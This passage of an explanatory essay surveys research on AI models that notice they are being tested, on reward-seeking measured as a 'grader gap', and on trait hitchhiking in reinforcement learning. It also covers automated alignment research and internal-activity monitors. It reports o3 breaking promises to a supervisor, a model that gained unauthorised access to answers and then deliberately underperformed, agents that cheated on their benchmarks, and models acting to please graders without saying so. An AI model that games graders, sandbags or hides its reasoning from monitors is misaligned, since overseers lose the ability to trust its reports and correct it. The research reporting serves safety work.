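Since then, researchers have found a trigger that nobody planted. Some models behave differently when they think someone is testing or grading them.

### Models that notice the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer doesn't share. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted. On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

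The improvement on new tests suggests that training removed the failure, but the researchers could not rule out that o3 improved partly because it recognized the tests. o3 often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the model more aware of this and more common when they made it less aware.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point to another result from that study. The training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. This fits the idea that a model can learn that graders want honesty in a particular setting instead of learning to be honest.

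Anthropic's system cards contain related evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, which could affect its behaviour. The Claude Mythos card describes an episode in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

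Models don't always behave differently when they know they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in more realistic audits, but Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often in realistic audits than in standard ones. Developers therefore have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of failure.

### Which authority a model follows

Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model follows its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, when the grader's scoring conflicts with the developer's intentions. They call this tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to observe because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developer intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

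Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may see the statement as a trap. In one transcript, a model did exactly that and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The researchers instead changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader preferred feature *f* and the developer preferred its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

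$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy shows *f*. If the documents merely made *f* more prominent in the model's mind, both rates would rise together and the gap would stay near zero.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

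| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this fine-tuning, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It became honest almost entirely because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. On 14 coding evaluations that tested harmless style choices, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during the run, though the strength of the trend varied. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed much less.

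Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose loyalties they had set themselves, and it identified the right authority each time on a short coding test. It also measured a rise from 33 to 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained to cheat on tests.

Reward-seeking is a particular problem for failure-finding because it can be present without causing a failure. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could make its code pass by writing the expected answers into it, but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. An attacker and a judge would find no failure to repair. If the model had cheated, training it on that failure might only have taught it that this grader checks for cheating.

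The o3 result concerns unreleased versions without safety training, so it does not describe the product OpenAI sold. It may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Apollo Research itself treats the larger issue as open, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists whether training against misaligned preferences will fail as one of its two central questions.

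### How training can spread a habit nobody rewarded

No developer sets out to reward thinking about the grader, but reinforcement learning can still make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the explanation from evolutionary biology, where a bird's long tail can spread because birds with long tails also tend to have other traits that help them survive. Let *z* measure how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that reply's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

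$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,z)$$

Training makes a trait more common whenever replies that show it tend to be reinforced more than replies that don't, even if the trait didn't contribute to the reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies include reasoning about the grader. These succeed 60% of the time, and the rest 50%. If a training step multiplies each reply's probability in proportion to its reward, the share that reasons about the grader rises from 10% to 11.8%. If the success rates stayed the same, the share would pass 80% after 20 steps. Real training steps are usually much smaller, but there are many more of them.

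Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. For example, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

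Varied training could favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader checks, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes, split evenly among ten kinds of task. Each trick can be practiced in 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to ten, while reward-seeking can still be useful in all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough. The boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in its starting rate can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

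If the hypothesis is right, the usual advice to train against as many kinds of attack as possible has a possible drawback. Varied attacks make blocking harder, because the target would need a separate defence for each one. But if the judge scores all the attacks in a similar way, variety should favour any strategy that works across them. That includes doing whatever the judge scores highly, as well as honestly doing what the user and developer want. Which of these the model learns probably depends on how easy each is to learn and how often the judge rewards something the developer didn't intend.

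### Ten repairs that held up on new tests

The strongest evidence that repairs can work beyond their training data comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 act as a safety researcher. For each of ten failures, five copies worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each copy read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model and shared the result with the other copies. The copies repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

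The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed, which falls sharply if one benchmark is neglected. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, compared with 57% for an ordinary average.

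The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and one other benchmark for each failure was entirely hidden from them. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, and how the result on the hidden benchmark differed.

| Failure | Gap closed | What the hidden benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
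| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from one of the same benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
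| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions, with repeated pushback from the user |

The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also ran audits with Petri, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and questioned the model for one, three or five turns. The trained models did better for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark, which is direct evidence that using a variety of benchmarks helps.

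Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, for comparison with the automated methods. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's summary, although the paper's chart shows 82% for the automated researchers.

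The comparison favored the agents, which had roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people couldn't see their results and try again. Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates the score. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent exploited the random error by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

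The hidden benchmarks and audits make narrow blocking an unlikely explanation for most of these gains. They are weaker evidence against test recognition, because benchmarks look like tests and the audits were short conversations staged by another language model. In the runs on small models, the automatic disqualification rule covered only general ability, not whether the model had become better at spotting tests. Models this small are probably bad at spotting tests anyway, so test recognition is less likely to explain these ten repairs, but for the same reason the small models are a poor guide to a frontier model.

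The tests on larger models also do not show that a repair lasts. The researchers repeated the training on each larger model, so the result shows that the method works on more than one model. They did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through later.

The repairs also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The rule for disqualifying methods missed these drops because the test had too few questions to reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

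A smaller experiment used conditions closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and with around 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so it was no longer an independent test.

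All of this work starts with a failure that people already know how to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people don't know how to measure a failure, automated research could convince them that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

### Realistic settings, untouched audits and internal checks

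Realistic scenarios are the most direct way to address test recognition, because a target can't save its good behaviour for tests if it mistakes them for real use. They are hard to build, and frontier models could still pick out most of the improved audits when shown them next to real transcripts. A developer can get around this by changing the target's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, and measuring how much its behaviour changes. That requires fine-tuning two copies of the model, which outside testers usually can't do with a commercial system.

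Another approach is to keep descriptions of particular tests out of the target's training data, so that it is less likely to recognise them. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) supports this but warns against removing general knowledge of how developers grade models. Current models sometimes meet an automated grader's literal criteria but ignore the point of the task. If they could no longer tell graders from people, they might treat people's requests the same way. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

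Keeping an audit out of training protects mainly against blocking. The audit also has to stay out of every other decision about the target, including the choice between candidate repairs. Skye and Eam's agent repaired the edited Gemma model using 338 questions that it could test on repeatedly, while the researchers reserved 337 others for the end. On the reserved questions, gradings that found harmful help fell from 470 to 1 out of 663. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 25 out of 348 (7.2%), a side effect that exceeded the five-percentage-point limit the agent's chosen version had met during development. Because the reserved questions came from the same two benchmarks as the others, they could not show how the model would behave in a different kind of situation.

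Checks on internal activity could in principle detect a tendency that the target never acts on in tests. They can also detect what its written reasoning leaves out. In tests of two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found that the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

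It is hard to know what to look for, because a tendency that builds up slowly over a long and varied training run may leave a fainter trace than a planted one. A developer should also avoid training the target on the monitor's readings. The target could then learn to satisfy the monitor as it might any other judge, and a low reading would no longer be good evidence that the tendency had gone.
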